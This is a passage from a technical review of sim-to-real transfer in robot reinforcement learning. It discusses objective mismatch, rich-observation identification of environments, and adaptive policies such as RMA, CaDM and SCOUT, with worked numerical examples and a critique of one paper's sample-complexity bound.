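The fitting procedures choose the simulator that best explains the recordings, in the hope that it will also train the best policy. It may not, a problem researchers call objective mismatch. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025) point out in *Closing the Sim2Real Performance Gap in RL* that a simulator's accuracy and variety are only proxies for performance in reality.

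Suppose a robot earns one point for each centimetre it pushes a cup towards the edge of a table, 9 cm away, and loses 100 points if the cup falls off. A gentle push always moves the cup 5 cm. A hard push moves it 6 or 10 cm with equal probability, so it earns $(6-100)/2=-47$ points on average. A simulator without randomness minimizes mean squared error by predicting 8 cm for the hard push. A policy trained in it pushes hard, because that earns 8 points in the simulator. A simulator that predicts 10 cm has a mean squared error of 8 instead of 4, but a policy trained in it correctly pushes gently. An accurate random simulator would also lead to gentle pushes, so the problem comes from choosing the best predictor among simulators that are all wrong.

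Dao and Fern saw something similar on the Go2 when they fitted learned corrections to match the full state one step ahead. The corrections gave strange outputs over longer runs, and the retrained policies did worse than the original. Fitting the corrections to match whole stretches of behaviour was safer.

Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, state what the simulator has to get right. Let $Q^\star(s,a)$ be the best return obtainable in reality after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q^\star_\theta(s,a)$ the same quantity in a simulator with parameters $\theta$. If both worlds have the same states and a unique best policy, the best simulated policy is also the best real one exactly when

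$$\arg\max_a Q^\star_\theta(s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^\star(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

The simulated returns may be wrong, as long as the best action is the same. The simulator that predicts 10 cm gives the hard push a return of −100 instead of −47, but this does no harm because the gentle push is still the best action. The designer could even keep the 8 cm prediction and subtract 4 points from the simulated reward for the hard push, so that it earns 4 and the gentle push earns 5.

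Many simulators can satisfy this condition, and Anand and colleagues suggest using predictive accuracy to choose among them. To find one, they use two nested loops. The inner loop trains a policy with weights $\phi$ in the simulator until its policy gradient $g(\phi,\theta)$ is zero. The outer loop runs that policy in reality and moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises the real return $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\left(\frac{d\phi}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi J,\qquad \frac{d\phi}{d\theta}=-\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial\phi}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}.$$

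The factor $d\phi/d\theta$ describes how the trained policy would change if the simulator changed, and simulated data are enough to estimate it. If the simulated friction rises, for instance, the policy learns to push harder. The factor $\nabla_\phi J$ describes whether pushing harder increases reward in reality, and estimating it takes real rewards. Unlabelled transitions can show that the cup moved 10 cm, but the outer loop also needs the reward for that movement.

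The main example is a simulated quadcopter that has to hover at a given point, with a second copy of the simulator standing in for reality. The simulated mass starts at half the true value of 33 grams, and a policy trained there hovers in the wrong place. The two nested loops bring the return close to the best possible, although the simulated mass settles at a value that is still wrong. Training the policy's weights further on the real system also reduces the gap. The nested method can get stuck at a local optimum, needs a lot of computation, and cannot help if no simulator in the family leads to the right policy.

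A designer could run the outer loop for a robot like the HoneyBadger, whose sensors provide every quantity in its reward formula, but for a dressing robot someone would have to score each attempt.

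## Identifying the real environment from unlabelled observations

The procedures in the previous section use recordings to correct the simulator's dynamics but take its reward function as given. Zhong and colleagues study the opposite mismatch, in which the simulators have the same dynamics as the real environment but different observations and rewards. After training in the simulators, their robot collects unrewarded observations in the real environment, estimates their distribution, and gives that distribution to the policy as an extra input. Zhong and colleagues cite two earlier theoretical studies of sim-to-real transfer, both of which assume that the real environment returns rewards.

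Suppose a robot sorts fruit in a packing hall. A colour sensor gives one number per fruit, and half the fruit is ripe. If the sensor is set correctly, unripe fruit reads about 4 and ripe fruit about 6. In some halls the sensor reads 2 points too high, so unripe fruit reads about 6 and ripe fruit about 8. In the simulator, the robot earns 1 point for accepting a ripe fruit or rejecting an unripe one. In the real hall it sees no reward. If the robot has only a single reading of 6, it can't tell whether to accept the fruit, but after a hundred readings from the same hall it can, because they cluster around 4 and 6 if the sensor is set correctly and around 6 and 8 if it reads too high.

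The idea comes from domain generalization in supervised learning, where a learner trains on labelled examples from several related sources, such as X-ray images from several hospitals, and must then label images from a new hospital without seeing its labels. The distribution of the new images is a clue to how the new hospital differs from the others. In Zhong and colleagues' version, each simulator is a source, rewards take the place of labels, and the real environment is the new source.

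### Few hidden states, many observations

The underlying model, the rich-observation MDP, comes from *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016). ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a guarantee of coming close to the best policy with high probability.) The model has a small number of hidden states but may produce infinitely many different observations. A robot with a camera in a building of twenty rooms never records exactly the same image twice, so an algorithm that learned a separate value for each image would never finish. Krishnamurthy and colleagues wanted the number of training episodes to depend on the number of rooms, not the number of images.

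In Zhong and colleagues' version, an episode lasts $H$ steps, with $A$ actions and at most $S$ possible hidden states at each step. Every episode starts in the same state. Action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to the same next state $T(s,a)$, in every simulator and in reality. The environment parameter $\theta$ changes only the probability density $D_{\theta,s}$ of the observations in state $s$ and the distribution of the rewards. The robot observes neither $s$ nor $\theta$.

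The algorithm relies on these fixed transitions, which mean that a sequence of actions from the start, called a path, leads to the same hidden state in every environment. If "left, left, right" leads to the third conveyor belt in one hall, it leads to the third belt in all of them. The robot can therefore collect observations from the same hidden state in many environments without knowing which state it is.

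The parameters of the simulators and the parameters $\theta$ of the real environment are drawn independently from the same prior distribution $\mu$. The aim is to find a policy whose return, averaged over real environments drawn from $\mu$, is at most $\epsilon$ below the average return of a robot that knows $\theta$ and uses the best policy for each environment.

### What has to be true

Zhong and colleagues make five assumptions.

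The first is that the current observation is enough to decide what to do. If two hidden states can produce the same observation, each action must have the same value $Q^*$ in both, where $Q^*$ is the best return obtainable after taking that action. This holds when every observation identifies its state, as a camera image does if each room looks different. It fails if the third and fifth belts both produce readings of 6 but accepting a 6 is worth more on one than on the other.

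The second assumption is that the designer can supply a finite list $\mathcal F$ of candidate value functions, called predictors, that includes the correct one. A predictor $f(D,x,a)$ takes the densities of observations in all the hidden states, the current observation $x$ and an action $a$, and returns a value between 0 and 1, so the returns have to be scaled to that range. The correct predictor $f^*$ satisfies

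$$f^*(D_\theta, x, a) = Q^*_\theta(x,a)\quad\text{for every } \theta,\ x \text{ and } a .$$

This equation can hold only if any two environments with the same observation densities give every action the same value, because the predictor receives $D_\theta$ and not $\theta$. This is the method's identifiability condition. Suppose two halls have identical sensors and fruit, but one customer wants ripe fruit and the other wants unripe fruit for storage. Then no $f^*$ exists, and the $\delta/2$ bound applies however many readings the robot takes.

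The condition can fail in a less obvious way if the proportion of ripe fruit also varies. A hall with a correct sensor and only ripe fruit gives readings of 6 all day, and so does a hall with a shifted sensor and only unripe fruit, yet the robot should accept everything in the first hall and reject everything in the second. As with the faulty force sensors in the push example, widening the simulator family has made the readings ambiguous.

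Krishnamurthy and colleagues show why the first two assumptions have to hold together. Their counterexample works like a combination lock. Each step has a good and a bad hidden state that look identical. One action keeps the robot in the good state, and any other sends it to the bad state for the rest of the episode. At the end, the robot earns 1 point with probability $\tfrac12+\epsilon$ if it chose correctly every time, and with probability $\tfrac12$ otherwise. The best policy needs only the current observation, because every step looks different. A list of predictors based on the full history can also include the correct one. Even so, any algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to $A^H/\epsilon^2$, because it learns nothing until it has tried the full combination. With 4 actions and 20 steps, there are more than a trillion combinations. Requiring the correct predictor to use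 only the current observation would rule this case out, because the value of an action in the lock depends on whether the robot is in the good or the bad state, and the observation doesn't reveal which.

The remaining three assumptions make it possible to estimate the densities and use the estimates safely. The densities must have smoothness $\alpha>1$, where $\alpha$ is roughly the number of derivatives they have. Each predictor must change by at most $C_L$ times the largest error in the densities it receives. Within each environment, the densities of any two different hidden states must differ by more than some $\zeta>0$ at some observation.

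The constant $C_L$ can be large enough to cause problems in practice. If two halls differ in their densities by at most 0.01 everywhere, and the value of accepting a fruit differs by 1 between them, then $C_L$ is at least 100. The required number of real observations grows at least as fast as $C_L^2$, so the method needs many of them when environments that look nearly alike require different behaviour.

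### Estimating a density

Kernel density estimation turns a list of observations into a density by placing a small bump on each observation and adding up the bumps. Given $n$ observations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with $d$ numbers each, the estimate at $x$ is

$$\hat D(x)=\frac{1}{n\,b^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa\!\left(\frac{x_i-x}{b}\right),$$

where the kernel $\kappa$ is the shape of the bump and the bandwidth $b$ is its width. For example, take the readings 3.8, 4.1, 4.3, 5.9 and 6.2, a bandwidth of 0.5, and a flat kernel that equals ½ within a distance of 1 and zero beyond it. Three readings lie within 0.5 of the value 4, so the estimate there is 0.6. It is 0.4 at 6 and zero at 5.

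A wide bump blurs real features of the density, which causes an error proportional to $b^\alpha$. A narrow bump covers few observations, so the estimate is noisy, with an error that grows roughly as $1/\sqrt{n b^d}$. The best compromise makes $b$ proportional to $n^{-1/(2\alpha+d)}$, and the largest error over all $x$ then shrinks as $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, up to logarithms. Turned round, an error of at most $\eta$ takes a number of observations on the order of

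$$\left(\frac1\eta\right)^{2+d/\alpha}.$$

Halving the error takes four times as many observations if the density is very smooth, and eight times as many if its smoothness $\alpha$ equals the observation's dimension $d$. With ten sensor readings per observation and $\alpha=2$, it takes 128 times as many. For a camera image of 64 by 64 pixels and the same smoothness, it takes $2^{2{,}050}$ times as many, so the method can't work on raw images unless their density is extraordinarily smooth. The kernel must also take negative values to benefit from a smoothness above 2. Zhong and colleagues build a suitable kernel from Legendre polynomials.

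### Training in the simulators

The algorithm first draws $B$ simulators from the prior. It then explores paths, starting with the empty one. In every simulator it replays the current path $n$ times, records the final observation each time and estimates the observation density there. If the new estimates are within $\zeta/2$ of those for an earlier path in every simulator, the two paths lead to the same hidden state and the algorithm doesn't extend the new path. Otherwise it extends the path by each of the $A$ actions.

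This test is reliable because $n$ is large enough to keep every estimate within $\zeta/4$ of the true value. Two estimates for the same state then differ by at most $\zeta/2$, while estimates for different states differ by more than $\zeta/2$. With 4 actions and 10 steps there are about a million full paths, but if at most 10 states are possible at each step, the algorithm visits at most $HSA=400$ paths.

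The next stage eliminates predictors. A correct value function is consistent from one step to the next: the value of an action equals its expected reward plus the value of the state it leads to. The amount by which a predictor violates this rule is its Bellman error. At the end of a path $p$, the algorithm repeatedly tries random actions in each simulator and computes, for every predictor,

$$\mathrm{Risk}(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(f(\hat D,x_i,a_i)-r_i-\hat V^f(p\circ a_i)\Big)^2 .$$

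Here $r_i$ is the reward, $p\circ a_i$ is the path extended by action $a_i$, and $\hat V^f$ is the predictor's own average estimate of the next state's value. The algorithm keeps a predictor only if its risk is close to the lowest in every simulator. The calculation needs estimates for the next state, so the algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode. It skips a branch where the remaining predictors' estimates of the state's value already agree.

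Suppose one predictor for the packing hall treats any reading above 5 as ripe, and another treats any reading above the hall's average as ripe. In halls with a correct sensor, the average is 5 and both predictors are right. In halls with a shifted sensor, the average is 7. There, the first predictor gives a value of 1 to accepting an unripe fruit that reads 6 and 0 to rejecting it, and both values are wrong. Half the fruit is unripe, so its mean squared error for a single decision is 0.5, while the second predictor's is 0. If all the simulators had correct sensors, both predictors would remain and the algorithm could pick either one. This is unlikely if enough simulators are drawn from the same prior as the real environment.

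Krishnamurthy and colleagues devised this elimination and the search that follows it for a single environment. Zhong and colleagues add the densities as an input and require each predictor to pass in every simulator.

The survivors may still include predictors that lead to bad behaviour. Two of them can assign a state the same value, 0.8, but give different actions there, only one of which earns 0.8. The final stage therefore picks a survivor, runs its policy in all the simulators and compares the average return with the elimination stage's estimate of the best return. If the two are within $\epsilon/2$ of each other, training ends. Otherwise, the policy must often have reached states where the algorithm skipped the elimination, so the algorithm runs the elimination along the paths the policy took and picks another survivor. Each round almost certainly covers at least one new state, so there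 are at most about $HS$ rounds.

### Choosing the behaviour in the real environment

The real environment then supplies the missing input. The robot replays the paths it explored in simulation, $n$ times each, records the observation at the end and ignores everything else. It estimates the real densities $\hat D_R$ in the same way as before. From then on, it follows the rule

$$\hat\pi(x)=\arg\max_a f(\hat D_R,x,a).$$

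At this stage the robot needs no rewards and trains no weights. The predictor already contains the right behaviour for every environment that the prior can produce, and $\hat D_R$ selects which behaviour to use. If the robot moves to another hall, it only has to collect new readings there, whereas an algorithm that learns directly from real rewards would have to start again.

### How many real episodes it takes

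Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting policy loses at most $\epsilon$ on average over the prior, and that the number of real episodes is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{H^2\sqrt A}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{S}{\delta}\right)^{2+d/\alpha}.$$

The target $\epsilon$ must also be small enough, relative to $\zeta$, that the density estimates can tell the hidden states apart.

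Each part of the formula has a source in the algorithm. The exponent comes from kernel density estimation. The factor $\sqrt A$ appears because the elimination stage tries actions at random. The average squared error over $A$ actions can be small even though the error for one particular action is up to $\sqrt A$ times larger. The factor $H^2$ appears because the error at each step includes the errors of all later steps, and a policy takes $H$ such steps. To keep the total below $\epsilon$, the algorithm allows each prediction an error of only

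$$\phi=\frac{\epsilon}{500\,H^2\sqrt A}.$$

Zhong and colleagues compare their result with learning directly in the real environment with rewards, for which the best bounds they cite are of order $H^5AS^2/\epsilon^2$ times the logarithm of the number of predictors. With ten steps, four actions, ten states per step and $\epsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new method needs about 4 million real episodes if the densities are very smooth and 8 billion if $\alpha=d$. Learning directly needs 4 billion.

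These figures leave out a factor of $HSA$, which is 400 in the example. The 4 million episodes are for one path, but the robot has to replay every path it explored in simulation, so a corollary in the appendix allows $HSA$ times as many real episodes. The theorem omits this factor, although its notation is supposed to hide only logarithms.

The robot can recover part of the loss. The simulations have already shown which paths lead to the same hidden state, and the transitions are the same in reality, so the robot needs to replay only one path to each state, or at most $HS=100$ paths.

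| Real episodes, without constants and logarithms | Very smooth densities | $\alpha=d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem as stated | 4 million | 8 billion |
| Counting every explored path | 1.6 billion | 3.2 trillion |
| Counting one path per hidden state | 400 million | 800 billion |
| Learning directly with rewards | 4 billion | 4 billion |

For very smooth densities, the corrected count is $H^5A^2S/\epsilon^2$, which is smaller than the direct bound by a factor of $S/A$. In this example, the simulators reduce the number of real episodes by a factor of 2.5, not 1,000, and they give no reduction when there are as many actions as states per step. With one path per state, the reduction is a factor of $S$. The advantage also disappears quickly for less smooth densities. When every path is counted, the method needs fewer episodes than direct learning only if $\alpha$ is more than about eight times $d$,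 whereas the theorem as stated would put that threshold at about 1.1 times $d$.

Even the lowest figure in the table is far more episodes than a robot could run. At ten seconds per episode, 4 million episodes take 15 months and 1.6 billion take 500 years. The constants raise these numbers further. The allowed error $\phi$ contains a factor of 500, and the density estimates must be more accurate still, which multiplies the number of real episodes by at least a million. The direct methods have large constants too, and in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' algorithm each elimination step alone uses one of about 2.5 million. The comparison therefore shows how the number of episodes grows but doesn't predict how many an experiment would need.

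The bound requires even more simulated data. In the example, it requires about 4 million simulators and $6\times10^{19}$ simulated episodes, again ignoring constants. That is hundreds of billions of times more simulated steps than Cha and colleagues used to train their humanoid. However, the number of predictors affects only the amount of simulation needed, so a designer can consider many more predictors without collecting more observations from the real environment.

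A step in the proof also fails as printed. Zhong and colleagues need the squared Bellman error of every surviving predictor to be at most $130\phi^2$, but their calculation gives $66\phi^2+64\phi$. That is at most $130\phi^2$ only if $\phi$ is at least 1, and in the example $\phi$ is one millionth. If the error were really that large, the same argument would require $\phi$ to be of order $\epsilon^2/(H^4A)$, and the number of real episodes per path would rise from 4 million to 16 trillion. The $64\phi$ term probably comes from a loose step, which bounds the effect of inaccurate densities on each squared error separately, even though the noise in the rewards averages out. The usual analysis of least squares with slightly wrong inputs gives a term in $\phi^2$ instead. The algorithm would then also have to eliminate predictors more strictly, because its current threshold contains a term proportional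 to $\phi$. With both changes, the scaling in the theorem should still hold.

### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee is an average over possible worlds, so, as with domain randomization, a policy can meet it and still fail completely in one of them. For example, a policy that is perfect in nine halls out of ten and earns nothing in the tenth satisfies the theorem for $\epsilon=0.1$. The theorem also requires the real environment to come from the same prior as the simulators, so it doesn't cover a real sensor that is off by 5 points if the simulated ones never are.

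The robot must start every real episode in exactly the same state, and $\theta$ must not change while it collects observations. If daylight alters the colour readings, the estimated density mixes several environments and may match none of them. The assumption of deterministic transitions is just as fragile. If an action has an unintended result 10% of the time, a ten-step path goes as planned in only about 35% of attempts, and most of the observations at its end may come from other hidden states. Krishnamurthy and colleagues left random transitions as an open question even for learning in one environment with rewards.

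Some of the paths may also be unsafe, because the robot collects observations in every hidden state its actions can reach, including ones that no sensible policy would visit. A delivery robot whose actions include driving down a staircase would have to do it repeatedly to record what the camera shows at the bottom. A designer could avoid this by removing dangerous actions from the model, or by using predictors that need densities only from safe states. The second option works only if those densities are enough to determine the values of the actions.

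Zhong and colleagues report no experiments. Their elimination stage has to check every predictor in a list, which is impractical for a long list, and the possible neural networks don't form a finite list. The algorithm is therefore impractical as written, but simpler methods can use its central idea. A designer who knows that only the sensor's offset varies doesn't need a complete density. The readings in a hall have a standard deviation of about 1, so the average of a hundred readings is accurate to about 0.1, which is enough to distinguish an average of 5 from an average of 7. A policy could take this average as an extra input. This method is less general, because if the proportion of ripe fruit also varies, the average no longer measures the offset alone.

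### Relaxing the model

Mahajan and Zhang (2023) later drop two of these restrictions in *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, allowing random hidden transitions and an inexact simulator. As in Zhong and colleagues' model, the environment parameter changes what the robot sees, for instance through its camera angle. But the policy is given the parameter, and every observation must identify its hidden state.

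Robust Conditional Bisimulation trains an encoder that turns an image and the camera angle into a short list of numbers, called a code. In simulation, it renders the same state from two angles and trains the encoder to give both images the same code. It also trains the encoder so that the distance between two states' codes matches the difference in their rewards and in the states that follow, even when the images come from different angles. The encoder then ignores details that affect neither the reward nor the motion, such as objects moving in the background. After training, the policy needs only the image and the camera angle, so it can run without rewards.

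Mahajan and Zhang bound how much an inexact simulator matters. Suppose the simulated rewards are wrong by at most $\epsilon_R$ and the next-state probabilities by at most $\epsilon_P$ in total variation distance. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the simulated and real returns of any policy differ by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

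With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards up to 1, the highest possible return is 100. An error of 0.001 in the transitions allows a difference in return of about 10, and an error of 0.01 allows a difference of 99, which makes the bound useless. The bound limits only the drop from simulation to reality, not the sim-to-real gap. A second result adds a term for simulated images that differ from real ones.

A third result covers a policy that receives the wrong parameter, for example after a knock has turned the camera. The bound on the lost return contains a term proportional to the distance between the assumed and the true parameter. This suggests that when a robot has to estimate the camera angle itself, a small error should reduce its return only slightly, provided the encoder and the policy both respond smoothly to their inputs.

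Mahajan and Zhang tested the method only in simulation, on walking, running and hopping robots, using images from a camera that watches them. For each training episode, they picked a random camera angle up to 45 degrees to either side, and they added bouncing spheres as a distraction. On all five tasks, the method scored higher than DeepMDP, which learns its features by predicting rewards and future states, and higher than an agent that learns by reconstructing the image. It also did best on a walking task when trained at angles within about 34 degrees and tested at 45. Performance fell considerably when they removed the parts of the training that compare images from different angles, which a simulator can supply but a single real camera cannot.

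Mahajan and Zhang leave detecting the parameter from unlabelled data to future work. Zhong and colleagues provide a guarantee for that step, but only when the simulators are exact and the motion is deterministic. A real robot usually has to identify its conditions from a few seconds of ordinary operation instead of millions of repeated episodes.

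## Inferring hidden conditions while the policy runs

A legged robot that steps from concrete onto ice has a fraction of a second to change its gait, which is too little time to retrain it. It can still adapt with fixed weights if it trained under many conditions and its inputs include the recent history, because the history is different on ice and leads the same network to produce different actions. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) explain in *RMA* that the history contains information about hidden conditions such as load and friction because these affect how much a joint's actual movement differs from the commanded one. For example, a knee commanded to straighten by 10 degrees might reach only 8 under a heavy load.

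### A policy with its own memory

The most direct design gives the policy a memory and trains it only to increase the return, without specifying what the memory should store. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm this way to push a puck to a target on a table. The simulator randomized 95 parameters, including the masses of the arm's links, the friction of the puck and the delay between actions. One branch of the policy is a recurrent network that updates its memory at every step from the state and the previous action. The other branch has no memory and receives the state and the target position. The final layers combine the two and output joint angles. The value function also receives the true parameters, which makes its feedback to the policy more accurate, but it is needed only during training.

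On the real arm, the recurrent policy succeeded in 25 of 28 trials. A policy without memory, trained on the same random simulators, succeeded in 8 of 12, and one given the last eight states and actions as extra inputs succeeded in 14 of 20. With so few trials, chance could explain the recurrent policy's lead, although that policy also did best in simulation. Its success rate stayed at about 90% when the researchers attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which reduced friction. What was randomized in training mattered more than memory. Success fell to 29% when training used a fixed delay between actions, and to 25% when it left out sensor noise.

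In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a policy with memory using automatic domain randomization. They reported signs of "emergent meta-learning" in deployment, meaning that the policy had learned to adapt in a way nobody had designed.

### A teacher with privileged information and a student without it

A recurrent policy has to learn how to walk and what to remember at the same time. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) calls reinforcement learning from scratch on long histories slow and difficult. Privileged learning, which *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) introduced for four-legged robots, separates the two problems. *Reinforcement Learning For Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024) describes its phases:

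1. The designer trains a teacher by reinforcement learning in simulation. The teacher receives the forces on the feet, their contact states and the shape of the terrain. A small network compresses these facts into a vector $l$, and the teacher acts on $l$ and the robot's state.
2. The designer trains a student that receives only sensor readings. A convolutional network, which detects patterns along the time axis, reads the last 100 observations (two seconds) and outputs an estimate $\hat l$. The student learns to reproduce both the teacher's action and its vector, by minimising

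$$\|a_{\text{student}}-a_{\text{teacher}}\|^2+\|\hat l-l\|^2 .$$

Only the student runs on the robot. Its training uses no rewards, because the teacher supplies the correct answer at every step. According to the 2024 review of legged locomotion, the 2020 robot crossed rough terrain better than robots with conventional controllers. *PA-LOCO* (2024) lists later variants, including one in which the student has a depth camera and another in which the teacher receives data on which motor has failed, so that the student learns to recognise the fault from the robot's motion.

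*SleepWalking* (2026) argues that the two-phase procedure adds training stages and may restrict the student to the information and behaviours that the teacher represents. Its own controller for walking without cameras has an estimator that infers the terrain and the robot's velocity from past body-sensor readings and passes both to the policy.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), by Kumar and colleagues, runs the teacher's own action network on the robot, so only the vector that describes the conditions has to come from a new source. The robot is Unitree's four-legged A1, which weighs about 12 kg.

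In the first phase, the simulator supplies a vector $e_t$ of 17 environment parameters: the payload's mass and position, the strength of each of the twelve motors, the friction and the local height of the terrain. An encoder $\mu$ compresses them into eight numbers, $z_t$, called the extrinsics. The policy $\pi$ receives $z_t$, its previous action, and a state $x_t$ of 30 numbers, which are the joint angles and velocities, the trunk's roll and pitch, and whether each foot touches the ground:

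$$z_t=\mu(e_t),\qquad a_t=\pi(x_t,a_{t-1},z_t).$$

Reinforcement learning trains $\mu$ and $\pi$ together for 1.2 billion steps, which takes about a day on a desktop computer. The reward increases with forward speed up to 0.35 m/s and penalizes wasted work, hard footfalls and slipping feet. Because $\mu$ is also trained on this reward, it learns to encode the conditions in $z_t$ according to how they should change the robot's gait.

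In the second phase, an adaptation module $\phi$ learns to estimate $z_t$ from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

$$\hat z_t=\phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\,a_{t-50:t-1}),\qquad \text{loss}=\|\hat z_t-z_t\|^2 .$$

$e_t$ is available in simulation, so the correct $z_t$ can be computed for every history. If the simulated robot walked with the true $z_t$ while collecting histories, they would contain only good walking, and $\phi$ would not be trained on stumbles. Kumar and colleagues therefore let the robot walk with $\phi$'s own estimates, which are poor at first, and label each history with the true $z_t$. This phase takes 80 million steps and three hours.

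On the robot, $\phi$ updates $\hat z$ ten times a second. The policy runs a hundred times a second with the latest $\hat z$ and outputs target joint angles, which a simple controller turns into torques. The encoder $\mu$ and the vector $e_t$ are used only in simulation. A single network that took the whole history as input could run only ten times a second on the robot's computer, and it produced an unnatural gait even in simulation.

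Estimating $z_t$ is easier than estimating the 17 parameters. The module doesn't need to separate a heavy load from weak motors, for instance, if both call for the same correction. The simulated tests support this choice:

| Policy | Information about the conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | True $z_t$, available only in simulation | 76.2% |
| RMA | $\hat z_t$ from the last half second | 73.5% |
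| Domain randomization without memory | None | 62.4% |
| System identification | Estimates of the 17 parameters | 56.5% |
| RMA without its adaptation module | None | 52.1% |
| Offline optimisation of $z$ | 40,000 samples from the test environment | 41.7% |

Each result is an average over three trained policies, with 1,000 episodes per policy. The test ranges were slightly wider than the training ranges, and the conditions changed about once a second, which explains why the slow offline method did so badly.

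On the real robot, the researchers ran five trials of each indoor task. RMA stepped off a 15 cm ledge in 80% of trials and crossed foam and a mattress in all of them, although it had never trained on soft ground. It carried up to 12 kg, twice the heaviest training load. Outdoors, it walked on sand and mud without failing and got down a flight of hiking-trail stairs in 70% of trials. Without the adaptation module, the robot rarely fell but stopped moving forward under loads above 8 kg. The researchers didn't test ordinary domain randomization on the robot, to avoid damaging it. The comparison with the module removed therefore favors RMA, because that version did worse than ordinary randomization in simulation.

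The robot also successfully crossed oily plastic with plastic-covered feet in 90% of trials. In one recorded trial, its feet start to slip after about two seconds, the knee torque and step rhythm become irregular, and two components of $\hat z$ shift. The rhythm then recovers, the torque settles at a slightly higher level, and $\hat z$ keeps its new value while the floor remains slippery. An operator can use this pattern as a reference for successful adaptation.

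### Learning the context by predicting motion

RMA needs a list of privileged facts, and a designer may not know which facts matter. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020), in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the list by learning the description of the conditions from prediction. In their method, CaDM, an encoder $g$ turns the last $K$ actions and changes of state into a context vector $z_t$. A forward model $f$ uses $z_t$ to predict the next state, and a backward model $b$ uses it to reconstruct the previous one. Training minimises

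$$-\frac1M\sum_{i=t}^{t+M-1}\Big[\log f(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,z_t)+\beta\log b(s_i\mid s_{i+1},a_i,z_t)\Big],$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the backward predictions. The same $z_t$ has to help with $M$ future steps, which favours properties that last, such as a body's mass. Lee and colleagues added the backward model to keep the context from fitting only the forward dynamics seen in training.

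CaDM's loss contains no rewards, so a designer could in principle add unlabelled real data to the training set. To choose actions, CaDM simulates candidate action sequences with $f$ and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Lee and colleagues assume that the formula for computing reward from predicted states is known.

All the CaDM tests were in simulation. On a half-cheetah with varying body mass, CaDM raised the average return of a strong model-based method from 2,020 to 7,087 for masses moderately outside the training range. A standard policy that received the context vector as an extra input also improved, from 808 to 1,224, but its results varied a lot between the five runs. The same policy with raw past transitions as extra inputs scored only 361. Context brought little or no gain on the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart.

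### An estimate with a measure of its uncertainty

A single vector $\hat z$ doesn't show how reliable it is. Han and Feng, whose bound on the cost of ambiguity appeared earlier, estimate a probability distribution instead. Their encoder turns each recorded transition $i$ into a Gaussian over $z$ with mean $m_i$ and variance $v_i$, then multiplies the Gaussians. The result has variance $v$ and mean $m$, given by

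$$\frac1v=\sum_i\frac1{v_i},\qquad m=v\sum_i\frac{m_i}{v_i}.$$

Ten transitions with a variance of 0.5 each give a combined variance of 0.05. The encoder trains together with networks that predict rewards and safety costs. A penalty on output distributions far from a standard Gaussian discourages the encoder from storing irrelevant details.

The method also makes the policy more cautious while the estimate is poor. One of the networks predicts a distribution of future safety costs. Early in deployment, the controller evaluates each action by the worst part of this distribution and, if that cost exceeds the limit, adjusts the action without changing any weights. As transitions accumulate, the evaluation includes more of the distribution. Simulations run before deployment determine how cautious the controller should be after each number of transitions.

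Han and Feng tested the method in new simulated environments with wider parameter ranges, which stood in for reality. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, ordinary domain randomization had a cost of 35.9 and a reward of 83, while the full method had a cost of 8.9 and a reward of 50. Without the extra caution, the cost was 10.1, so the embedding accounts for most of the reduction in cost. Because the encoder reads rewards, the results may not carry over to a deployment without them. The caution rule also counts transitions without checking how informative they are, so a robot that stands still would collect hundreds of them and become less cautious without learning anything about the floor.

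### Correcting a belief after a failed attempt

In the designs above, nothing checks the estimate against what happens next. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, add such a check for tasks that a robot can attempt several times, such as lifting a bar whose centre of mass is hidden. Their method, SCOUT, stores its belief about the conditions in a vector $q$. Both the policy and a forward model $f$ take $q$ as input. After $T$ attempts, SCOUT

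1. compresses the observation that followed each attempt into a short code $E(o_{t+1})$,
2. uses $f$ to predict that code from $q$, the earlier observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$,
3. adjusts $q$ by a few steps of gradient descent on the average error,

$$L(q)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|f(q,a_t,o_t)-E(o_{t+1})\big\|^2,\qquad q\leftarrow q-\alpha\nabla_q L(q),$$

and then lets the policy choose the next attempt with the new $q$. All network weights stay frozen. If the bar tilts to the left when $f$ predicted that it would stay level, the update should move the belief towards a centre of mass further to the left, and the next grip follows.

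SCOUT trains on simulated histories that mix correct actions with random mistakes. After each simulated update of $q$, training adjusts the networks and the starting belief so that the policy gives a high probability to the correct next action, which the simulator computes from the hidden properties. This is imitation learning, so it needs no simulated reward.

In simulation, Li and colleagues compared SCOUT with two versions of its policy, one that encodes the history in a single pass and one that doesn't adapt. On three tasks with a continuous hidden property, SCOUT needed an average of 3.4, 4.1 and 2.8 attempts. The history encoder needed about half an attempt more on each, and the policy without adaptation needed 6.4, 8.0 and 5.0. The difference between SCOUT and the history encoder was much larger on doors that look alike but open in four different ways, where they succeeded in 97% and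 68% of runs, respectively.

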